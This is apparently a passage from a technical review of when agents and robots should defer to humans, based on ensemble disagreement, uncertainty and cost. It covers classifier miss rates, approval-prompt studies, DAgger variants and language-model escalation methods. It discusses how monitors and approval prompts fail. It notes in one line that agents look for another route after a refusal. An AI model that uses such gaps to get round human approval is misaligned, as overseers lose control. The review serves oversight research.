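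Such a filter also has a threshold problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a fast first stage and for the full classifier, which re-examines whatever the first stage flags. The first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The full classifier blocked 0.4 per cent and missed 17 per cent, though both miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

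The best threshold depends on the reviewer's error rate as well as on the ensemble. In the example with 10,000 actions, a designer could send a human either the actions that the first stage blocks or those that the full classifier blocks. The first stage would produce 935 questions and miss 6.6 errors, while the full classifier would produce 123 questions and miss 17. If the human never errs, the first stage costs less, at about $11,300 against $17,600, but if the human errs 1 per cent of the time, the full classifier costs less, at about $18,800 against $20,600.

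Fatigue makes this dependence stronger, because each question can lower the reviewer's attention to the next. The term c should include that effect, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much to add. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates the effect with an assumed rate of fatigue. In the simulation, asking fewer questions helped only if the remaining questions were the ones that mattered, and the ranking of policies changed with the assumed rate.

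### Asking while recovery is possible

A disagreement score for only the next step can stay low until it is too late to ask a human. Suppose an agent has to convert a set of database files to a new format. It plans to switch off the nightly backup, then overwrite the original files with the converted ones. The ensemble members agree that switching off the backup is harmless, but they disagree about whether the conversion preserves every record. If the operator usually takes eight hours to reply and the conversion has to start in six, the agent should already have asked.

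Small doubts also accumulate over many steps. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of error at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one error. But asking at the start isn't always best, because a reversible step, such as converting a copy of one file, may settle the doubt without a human.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turned this comparison into a rule. Their program samples many models of how a patient's condition may develop and computes two values under each. V_continue is the value of following the treatment program for now, including the option of deferring later. V_defer is the value of handing over to the clinician immediately. The program defers when

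P(V_continue < V_defer − c) > τ

where c is the cost of deferral and τ is the threshold. The sampled models act as an ensemble, and the left side is the share that favours asking now. Joshi and colleagues tested the rule in three simulators against a version that considered only the immediate reward and uncertainty. Higher values are better.

| Simulator | Never defers | Looks one step ahead | Looks at later steps |
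|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 4.88 | 4.87 | 5.85 |
| Sepsis | −0.83 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Diabetes | 25.8 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

Looking further ahead made a large difference only in the artificial example, which the researchers designed so that bad decisions brought good rewards at first and harm later. In the other two examples, the treatment program's mistakes also lowered the immediate reward, so the simpler version caught most of them. The method is therefore most useful for harm that gives no early sign. The rule covers only when to ask, so robots that hand over control for longer periods also need a separate threshold for taking it back.

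### What the human needs to see

Asking the human at the right time helps little if they cannot tell how to answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Such a command may be harmless on its own but still complete something the user has forbidden.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much more information helps people judge an agent's proposals. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so only someone who knows where the data came from can see the problem. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged six harmless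 and six unsafe proposals.

| Prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them around the consequence seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the 95 per cent interval for that difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions under each of the last two prompts. Better prompts also take longer to answer. At 33.2 seconds per question, a reviewer would need more than five hours to answer the 575 questions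 in the earlier example.

An ensemble can supply the specific objection that caused the question, which an ordinary prompt lacks. For the snapshot, the prompt could state that one of five models predicts the deletion will destroy the only copy of the March customer records, because the backup index lists no other. The operator then knows what to check. Reporting only that four of five models rated the deletion acceptable might instead encourage the operator to side with the majority. A network that outputs only −2.0 cannot supply such a reason, so the designer has to train members to predict named consequences as well as values. Hossain and colleagues did not test prompts of this kind.

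Joshi and colleagues propose telling the clinician which kind of uncertainty led to the deferral. High epistemic uncertainty suggests getting a second opinion or more data, while high aleatoric uncertainty calls for managing the risk carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the action can be undone, and points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. An operator who refuses to delete the snapshot should therefore be able to record whether the refusal covers only that command or any action that would destroy the data.

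## Robots that hand control to an expert when their policies disagree

A robot can learn a task by imitating an expert. In behavioural cloning, the expert demonstrates the task, and a program trains a policy, called the novice, to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small errors take the novice into situations that the expert never entered, where it has no examples to follow, so its errors grow.

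Interactive imitation learning keeps the expert involved while the novice practises. Its best-known algorithm, DAgger, works in rounds:

1. The novice and the expert share control of the robot, and a decision rule picks whose action the robot carries out at each step.
2. The program records the expert's choice in the situations the robot reaches, including those the novice led it into.
3. It adds these records to the training data and retrains the novice.

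In the original version, a weighted coin toss determines who has control, favouring the expert at first and the novice later. A novice about to drive off the road therefore has the same chance of keeping control as one on a clear stretch. From 2018, roboticists tried replacing the coin toss with a test of whether the members of an ensemble agree.

### Two tests before the novice may act

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used an ensemble as the novice and took the mean of its members' actions, ā, as the novice's proposal. The novice acts only if it passes two tests:

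- Doubt: the variance of the members' actions is at most χ.
- Discrepancy: the squared distance between ā and the expert's action is at most τ.

If it fails either test, the robot carries out the expert's action.

The doubt test compares the members with one another, so the program can run it without the expert. The discrepancy test compares the novice with the expert, so the expert has to choose an action before the program can decide whose action to use. That is acceptable in training, when the program collects the expert's choices anyway, but an agent that defers to save the expert's time can use only the doubt test. The full rule needs the expert at every step, either to act when the novice fails the doubt test or to provide an action for comparison when it passes. Menda and colleagues suggest that their rule asks the expert fewer questions because the program needs the comparison only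 when the novice passes, but the expert has to choose an action in both cases.

The researchers first tried the tests on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum's state is just its angle and speed, so they could map where each test let the novice act. The expert was a formula from control theory, and the novice was a set of ten networks. In each round, the researchers adjusted χ and τ until both tests let the novice act in the same share of the map, and they increased that share every round.

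The doubt test let the novice act in states close to those in the training data. The discrepancy test let it act in states scattered across the state space, including some dangerous ones where it agreed with the expert by chance. The novice trained under the doubt test learned to balance the pendulum from a much larger set of starting states, and none of its training runs entered dangerous states.

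In a second version, the thresholds stayed fixed for six rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times. With the doubt threshold χ at 0.001, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover. With the discrepancy threshold τ at 0.1 or 0.05, it sometimes did, and the lower value reduced the failures but slowed learning. This comparison is less even than the first, because the discrepancy test let the novice act in a region many times larger than the doubt test did. The doubt test was probably safer partly because it left the expert in control more often.

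The other experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose actions each consist of six numbers. The novice had five networks and trained for seven rounds. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold, sampled each setting 100 times, and scored the novice both alone and together with the expert. For the same drop in the joint score, the doubt test produced a better novice than the discrepancy test. Applying both tests improved the joint score in all five combinations they tried, but it improved the novice in only one, and only slightly. HalfCheetah has no strict definition of failure, so they used a low joint score as a proxy for danger.

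### Does doubt mean danger?

The doubt test measures how unfamiliar a state is, and Menda and colleagues treat this as a sign of how close the state is to failure. They reason that a competent expert stays well away from danger, so demonstrations contain few dangerous states, and a state unlike the demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous.

In a driving experiment, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a human driver decide when to take over from an ensemble that was learning to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each time the driver took over, the program recorded how much the ensemble's members disagreed. It set the doubt threshold at the mean of the last quarter of these records, which came from when the ensemble was best trained.

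Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to sort starting positions in a simulator, then measured how well the trained novice policy drove from each group. The threshold did not determine whether the expert or the novice drove.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

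Both groups came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so the ensemble was distinguishing between situations that looked fairly similar. However, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to be marked as safe on maps of the road around the test car.

Even below the threshold, the novice collided about once every 1.6 km. Because the threshold is a mean, the driver must also have made some takeovers, perhaps half, when doubt was lower. The driver saw a reason to step in at those moments, but an ensemble using this threshold would not have handed over control.

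Menda and colleagues concede that their reasoning fails at "bottlenecks", where the task requires the expert to come close to danger. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. Every demonstration of feeding includes this movement, so the ensemble members have many examples and tend to agree, although a small error could hurt someone. The members may also disagree widely when all their proposals are harmless, for example when a robot arm swings through an empty space that no demonstration covered.

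### When to give control back

A robot that calls for help also needs a rule for ending the expert's turn. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculated how much time frequent switching takes. If one action takes 1 unit of time and one switch between robot and human takes L units, a supervisor who steps in ten times for two actions each spends 20L + 20 units, since each intervention involves two switches. Stepping in twice for ten actions each takes only 4L + 20 units.

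An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the novice's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set limit. The same prediction starts and ends the expert's turn, so control can return to the novice after a single correction. LazyDAgger starts the expert's turn in the same way but, to avoid constant switching, ends it only when the novice's proposed action comes within a smaller distance of the expert's. It can measure that distance directly because the expert is already acting.

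The researchers compared the methods on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. They ran ten trials of each method, and the counts below are totals over those trials.

| Method | Successful trials | Switches | Expert actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, no expert | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

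LazyDAgger switched control between the robot and its supervisor 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but needed 43 supervisor actions rather than 34. It therefore took less of the supervisor's time whenever a switch lasted more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In three simulated running tasks, with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger.

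LazyDAgger doesn't use an ensemble, but an agent that defers on disagreement could also resume control too early. Its disagreement score may drop as soon as the expert has brought it back to familiar states, before the difficult part is over. If an operator takes over a file conversion from a storage agent, the agent could wait to resume until its proposed commands match the operator's. A better rule for when to resume can't fix a failure to request help. In both of LazyDAgger's unsuccessful trials, the robot didn't call for help even though its action was far from the one the expert would have chosen.

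### Adding an estimate of risk

ThriftyDAgger was designed for bottlenecks. It measures novelty by the variance among five networks, each trained on a bootstrap resample of the expert's data. A separate network estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with later success counting for less. The risk is then

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

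The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, but novelty should already have triggered a request in those states. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the expert's and its estimated risk is low. The supervisor's question budget, here 1 per cent of steps, determines both thresholds for asking.

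Hoque and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. They also tested versions without one of the signals. The last column counts the expert's actions during interactive training, excluding the initial demonstrations.

| Signals used | Success without help | Success with help | Expert actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 4,153 |
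| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 936 |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 2,555 |

In the first column, disagreement alone seems to perform much worse than disagreement combined with risk. However, the combined version collected more than four times as many corrections, so some of its advantage may come from having more training data.

The second column is more relevant to deferral. Without help, the two single-signal robots did equally well. With help, the robot that used only novelty succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, while the one that used only risk succeeded in 12. The novelty robot also asked for help more often, 30 times compared with 12, and 20 runs are too few for a precise comparison. But requests based on disagreement were clearly useful, even if they missed some difficult moments.

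A block-stacking task gives stronger evidence that the novelty signal helps. A robot that used only the risk signal received 1,922 corrections and then succeeded in 8 of 100 runs without help. A robot that used only novelty received 841 corrections and succeeded in 31 runs, and one that used both signals received 4,196 corrections and succeeded in 52. Disagreement seems to have led the robot to ask for more informative corrections, and risk seems to have added something novelty could not provide.

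In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With methods where the robots ask for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly and decided when to step in. The table shows averages per participant.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
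| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who waited for ThriftyDAgger's requests completed more tasks than those who watched all three robots. Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. The study didn't test a version that requested help based on disagreement alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the ensemble.

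Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs using camera images. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with human help, with an average of 0.4 interventions per run. After training under human gating, it succeeded in 10 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help.

### Sharing control instead of switching it

Switching control is harder when a robot is in constant motion, because the human needs time to react and the robot's commands can change abruptly at the handover. Kobayashi (2026) encountered both problems in *CubeDAgger*, with a four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls in a net while a person steered it by hand.

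Under EnsembleDAgger, the novice kept control early in the runs even though it was moving wrongly. The person made exaggerated movements to regain control, and the robot hit the walls when control suddenly switched. A novice with so little training should have failed the doubt test. It may have passed because its ten members shared their hidden layers and differed only in their output layers, so their proposals may have been similar at first. Kobayashi also points out that nobody knows in advance how much the members' outputs will differ, which makes a doubt threshold hard to choose.

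CubeDAgger makes three changes:

- Training keeps the members within a set distance of the expert's action but prevents them all from matching it exactly, so that their spread stays meaningful.
- The robot carries out a weighted compromise between the members' actions and the human's, and the human's weight grows as their action departs from the members' average.
- Slowly varying noise in the novice's actions leads it into new situations without making the robot shake.

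In three simulated tasks with 21 random seeds each, EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy limit performed much worse than the expert during data collection. With a strict limit, it performed well during data collection but produced a less robust policy. CubeDAgger's policies were more robust to disturbances than those from either version of EnsembleDAgger, and its performance during training rarely fell below the expert's worst.

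Kobayashi ran three half-hour training sessions with CubeDAgger on the real robot, and the resulting policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. He stopped EnsembleDAgger after one session because it put too much strain on the person steering. The comparison therefore illustrates the danger of sudden switching but doesn't measure how often it causes harm.

Blending doesn't save the human any attention, because they have to steer throughout. It also works only when a compromise between two actions makes sense, such as a robot moving at a speed between two proposed speeds. A storage agent choosing whether to delete a snapshot has no such middle option.

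### Reinforcement learners that ask for advice

Related work uses uncertainty to decide when a reinforcement learner should consult a teacher, which can be a person or another program. The learner still receives rewards, so the teacher isn't its only source of information. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed a learner that asks for advice when its value estimates for a state vary widely, which they take as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The design allows for a teacher who has limited time and sometimes gives poor advice.

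In a grid world and the video game Pong, this learner did better than learners that received no advice, asked for it at random, or used an earlier method called Importance Advising. The comparison with random requests is the most informative, because it suggests that the variation in value estimates identified states where advice was more useful than usual. But these tasks measure how well advice helps a program learn. A bad move in Pong only loses a point, so the results don't show whether the learner would ask before an irreversible mistake.

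*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds the option of reusing past advice. The program builds a model of the teacher from that advice, then uses uncertainty to choose between asking the teacher, following the model, and acting alone. This uses up a fixed budget of requests more slowly, but the program could apply an old answer to a case that only looks similar.

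Nuttall (2022) observed in a master's thesis that many such methods rely on ensemble variance, although researchers had done little to compare it with alternatives. Nuttall compared bootstrapped ensembles to dropout and to networks that predict their own variance.

### Failure detectors for diffusion policies

Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements. These policies can reproduce several ways of doing a task, whereas Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly favours one. Two samples from the same diffusion policy can therefore differ even when both would succeed.

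Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores for detecting failures in diffusion policies and in flow policies, a similar type that can generate movements faster. None of the nine measured disagreement within a deep ensemble. The researchers say ensembles have long been the standard way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but take a lot of computation because they require training and running several models. This would be a bigger problem for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements.

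STAC, an existing method, is the closest of the nine to ensemble disagreement. It samples many action sequences from a single policy and checks whether the policy's plans stay consistent over time. logpZO, the score that did best, measures only how unusual the robot's observations are and does not use the proposed actions. A network learns to transform observations from successful runs into values that resemble random noise. The score for a new observation is the squared length of its transformed value, ‖z‖², which grows as the observation departs from those in the successful runs.

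Xu and colleagues report that their method detected failures more accurately and sooner than STAC and a second existing detector, which clusters observations, both in simulation and on physical robots. This favours measuring unfamiliarity directly over checking a policy's plans against one another. It doesn't show whether a deep ensemble would have done better or worse. Xu and colleagues say that another kind of detector outperformed deep ensembles in earlier work. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data, and treats a large copying error as a warning. They add that its results depend heavily on its design.

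The method raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction. The threshold changes over the course of the task, because a score that is normal while a robot grasps a towel may be unusual while it folds one. The method calculates the threshold from successful runs, so it can limit the rate of false alarms in similar runs, but it can't limit the rate of missed failures without examples of failure.

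These detectors also monitor runs for failures as they happen, and may raise the alarm only after something has gone wrong, for example when the robot has failed to fold the towel.

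## Language-model agents that escalate when answers or models disagree

Agents built on large language models write their actions as text, such as shell commands or calls to software tools, so a program can't compute the variance of those actions directly, as it can with the numbers that robot policies output. Designers can rarely afford to train several large models from scratch, so they build ensembles from whatever they can vary cheaply. Research on these agents often calls deferral to a human "escalation."

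### Four kinds of ensemble

The easiest ensemble to build is a set of repeated samples from one model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different commands on different runs.

All these samples come from a single ensemble member with one set of probabilities, p, so the entropy score that isolates disagreement is H(p) − H(p) = 0. Lin and colleagues point out that this score attributes all of the model's uncertainty to chance, even where the cause is missing knowledge. The scatter among the samples estimates H(p), the model's total uncertainty. If a storage agent names a different server each time it states where the second copy of a snapshot is, it probably doesn't know. If it alternates between compressing the snapshot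 and archiving it, both actions may be fine. The scatter looks the same in both cases, and there is hardly any when the model gives a high probability to a mistake.

A program can also run one model under several prompts by rewording the instruction, changing the worked examples or reordering the documents. This exposes answers that depend on how the prompt is presented. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the order of conflicting documents can change a model's answer to a biomedical question. If each prompt states a different reading of a vague request, differences between the answers can also show that the request is ambiguous. But every prompt uses the same model parameters, so if the model makes the same error under all of them, the answers agree and the error goes undetected.

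A designer can fine-tune several variants of one base model by training a small set of added parameters several times on the company's own records. This requires access to the model's parameters. Disagreement among the variants indicates which questions those records don't settle, such as whether tagged snapshots may be deleted, but it is a weak signal of mistakes in the base model they share.

An ensemble of different models, ideally from different developers, has the best chance of exposing a mistake by any one of them. The models can still make the same mistake, and they also disagree when one is weaker or less up to date.

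### Comparing actions written as text

Suppose five samples give the commands below for freeing space in a folder that also contains a file called `snap-march-orders.db`. The commands `rm` and `unlink` delete files, `gzip` compresses a file, and the asterisk matches any ending. The letters show which commands each comparison method groups together.

| Command | By exact text | By program name | By effect |
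|---|---|---|---|
| `rm snap-march.db` | A | A | A |
| `rm ./snap-march.db` | B | A | A |
| `unlink snap-march.db` | C | B | A |
| `gzip snap-march.db` | D | C | B |
| `rm snap-march*` | E | A | C |

Grouping by exact text puts every command in its own group, so the share of dissenting votes is 0.8, although three of the commands do the same thing. Grouping by program name lowers the share to 0.4 but puts the last command, which also deletes the orders file, in the largest group. An agent that then ran a command from that group could delete the wrong file. Grouping by effect also gives 0.4, but it puts the last command in a group of its own. Even one added space can change which files a command deletes. `rm old*` deletes the files whose names start with "old", while `rm old *` deletes every ordinary file in the folder.

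Many agents call tools by giving a tool name and labelled arguments. A program can standardize these calls before comparing them, for example by writing out full file paths and filling in default settings. This would recognize the first two commands as identical but still treat `rm` and `unlink` as different. Calls that match in every argument usually do the same thing, so the remaining errors are mostly false alarms, in which equivalent calls are counted as disagreement.

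For ordinary prose, researchers often use semantic entropy. This method groups answers that imply each other, as judged by a second model, and computes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. Lin and colleagues warn that this test doesn't carry over to actions. Two different database queries can return the same result, and two identical calls can have different results if the system has changed in between. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do.

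The most direct method is to run each command on a disposable copy of the system and compare which files change. This would catch the deletion of the orders file. The method doesn't work for sending an email or making a payment, and the copy may lack the other program that depends on the deleted file.

A designer can avoid the comparison by making the model choose from a fixed list of actions. Agreement is then easy to count, but the right action may be missing from the list.

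### Twenty prompts for one robot

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot following plain-language instructions should ask a human for help. For example, a person might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option is labeled with a letter, and the model is asked to choose one. Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities for the five letters to select a set of options, and the robot asks a human if the set contains more than one.

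One baseline, an ensemble of prompts, ran the model 20 times with randomly chosen worked examples and used the share of runs that picked each option as that option's probability. It then added options to the set, starting with the most popular, until their combined share passed a target.

Ren and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated task of moving blocks and bowls, with 200 trials per method in each setting. When the target was loose, the ensemble achieved a high success rate with little human help, but it took 20 times as much computing time. In some cases, none of the 20 prompts led the model to choose the right letter. That option then had a probability of zero, so tightening the target could not bring it into the set, and beyond a certain point asking more questions no longer improved the success rate. KnowNo uses the letter probabilities directly, and these are rarely exactly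 zero.

The ensemble also did not consistently meet its success targets. This doesn't show that disagreement is a poor signal, because Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 labelled examples but not the ensemble. They suggest applying conformal prediction to an ensemble's probabilities as future work.

The tests on physical robots did not use the ensemble because of its cost. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that its instructions only partly stated. KnowNo completed 74 per cent of the trials, compared with 38 per cent for a version that never asked for help, but it needed help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. A calibrated threshold makes the success rate predictable, but the robot still has to ask often when its instructions leave so much open.

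### ReDAct: deferring to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on an agent's individual steps. When a small, cheap model is uncertain, the agent defers to a larger model and carries out whatever action that model chooses, without involving a human.

The agent first writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate call, picks one command from a list. To find out which stage gives the better warning, the researchers ran Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, which produced 2,411 steps. Another model, GPT-5.2, labelled 1,555 of them correct and 856 incorrect, and no human check of the labels is reported. GPT-5.2 was told to mark a step as incorrect if it repeated earlier work, wandered or handled irrelevant objects, so the labels identify wasted steps more than harmful ones.

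The table gives the probability that an incorrect step receives a higher score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The first three scores need only one run of the model, while the others compare several samples.

| Score | What it measures | Action | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | How improbable the whole output was | 0.704 | 0.682 |
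| Perplexity | The same, adjusted for length | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples over different meanings | 0.665 | – |
| Lexical similarity | Overlap in wording between samples | 0.579 | – |
| Number of semantic sets | How many different meanings occur | 0.545 | – |

Uncertainty about the action was a better warning than uncertainty about the reasoning, probably because reasoning can vary in many ways without changing the choice. Every score that drew on several samples, including nine that the table leaves out, did worse than the three scores from a single run. Piatrashyn and colleagues therefore used only the single-run scores for deferral, so the agent's results are not evidence about disagreement.

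One likely reason disagreement was a weak signal is that sampling only estimates a probability the model already provides. The agent's output had to match a listed command exactly, so for a given piece of reasoning, the probability of that output equals the share of votes the command would receive over endless samples. If the model gives its chosen command a probability of 0.9, five samples will all agree on it 59 per cent of the time and show none of the remaining uncertainty. Semantic grouping may also suit prose better than short commands. The test did not measure disagreement between models that have learned different things, because the ensemble included no fine-tuned variants and no second model.

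The researchers then ran 400 new ALFWorld tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the larger model.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Defers at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Defers when perplexity is high | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

Deferring on perplexity matched the larger model with about 15 per cent as many calls and 36 per cent of the cost. But deferring at random gave about 70 per cent of the same improvement over the small model. Using perplexity added only 3.8 percentage points over random deferral, and the standard deviations of the two results were 1.1 and 2.6 points. In MiniGrid, a simulation in which the agent must find a key and open a door, the same pair of models completed 95 per cent of tasks when deferring on perplexity and 93 per cent when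 deferring at random, while GPT-5.2 alone completed 99 per cent.

In ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, the agent called the larger model mostly late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. A late call can still help the agent find a missing egg, but it would be useless after an irreversible deletion. The agent also deferred 3.6 times per task on average, which would be a burden if a human had to answer each call.

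### Leaving the decision to the model

A simpler design lets the model decide whether to ask a human, without using a disagreement score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, examined how eight language models make that choice. The models predicted recorded human decisions or judgments, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would consider a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a human, although no person answered the escalated cases.

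Under the cost rule, if an error is four times as bad as asking the human a question, and the human never errs, the model should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below 75 per cent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included a statistic in most prompts, such as that a simple rule had been right for 91 per cent of similar applicants, to separate a model's threshold from its estimate of its own accuracy. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

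| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

These baseline prompts did not mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But the models' thresholds vary widely, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. If told that a prediction is 80 per cent reliable, GPT-5-mini would usually act, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. An ensemble that voted on whether to escalate would therefore show disagreement even between models with the same information about the risk. It is safer to compare the models' predictions and apply one threshold to the result.

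The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When the prompt contained no statistic, they escalated as if they were right 76 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but their actual average accuracy was 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80 per cent and an actual accuracy of 78, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments.

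Instructions helped some models more than others. With the cost ratio of four, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0 per cent of the time. Stating the costs in the prompt raised this to 63.9 per cent, while letting the model reason at length without mentioning costs left it almost unchanged at 61.9 per cent. Doing both raised it to 78.8 per cent, and raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent.

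Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including on a film-preference task it had not been trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model's score on two of the datasets fell to about 84 per cent over a range of cost ratios, and to between 48 and 68 per cent at the ratio of four. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

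Training can thus teach a model how to act on an estimate of its reliability. The estimate itself could come from a disagreement score calibrated on past cases. The study did not test this, and ReDAct suggests that repeated samples add little when token probabilities are available. Repeated samples may be more useful when a provider hides those probabilities. Ensemble members with different training could contribute information that the model's own judgment lacks.

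In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a separate model learns to predict the probability that a language model has labelled a piece of online content correctly, and a human reviews the case if that probability is too low. The predictor's inputs include the language model's stated confidence. A designer could add a disagreement score to these inputs and measure whether the predictor then catches errors it would otherwise miss.

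### Using agreement to choose who decides

A program can act when two models agree and otherwise consult a stronger model or a person. How much this helps depends on how capable the second model is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers from other model families with review by the original model. The most capable reviewers had F1 scores of about 32 at finding defects, compared with 28.6 for one form of same-model review, but this difference was not statistically significant. Lightweight reviewers scored between 24.0 and 27.0, no better than a same-model baseline of 27.1.

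Using a reviewer with different training also introduced a new kind of false alarm. Of the 1,995 false alarms from cross-model review, 187 seemed to reflect the reviewer's own training data, according to an unvalidated keyword search. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. A storage agent that used a newly released command could trigger the same false alarm every day.

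Asking a human only about objections labelled "major" or "critical" would filter out a smaller share of false alarms when a different model does the review than when a model reviews its own work. Those labels appeared on 54.7 per cent of false alarms in cross-model review, against 28.2 per cent in self-review. They also appeared on more of the correct objections in cross-model review, 70.0 per cent against 54.5 per cent.

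A system can add models until the vote is clear enough. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Morandi (2026) that applies a classical sequential test to debates between agents. The program adds up the evidence that the current consensus is right until the total crosses one of two limits. It accepts the answer at the upper limit and escalates or abstains at the lower one.

Suppose each model is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and errs independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. To keep errors to about 5 per cent in either direction, the odds must exceed 19 to 1, which takes a lead of three votes (64 to 1), since a lead of two gives only 16 to 1. The program can accept an answer if the first three models agree, and send the case to a human if several more votes don't produce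 a lead of three.

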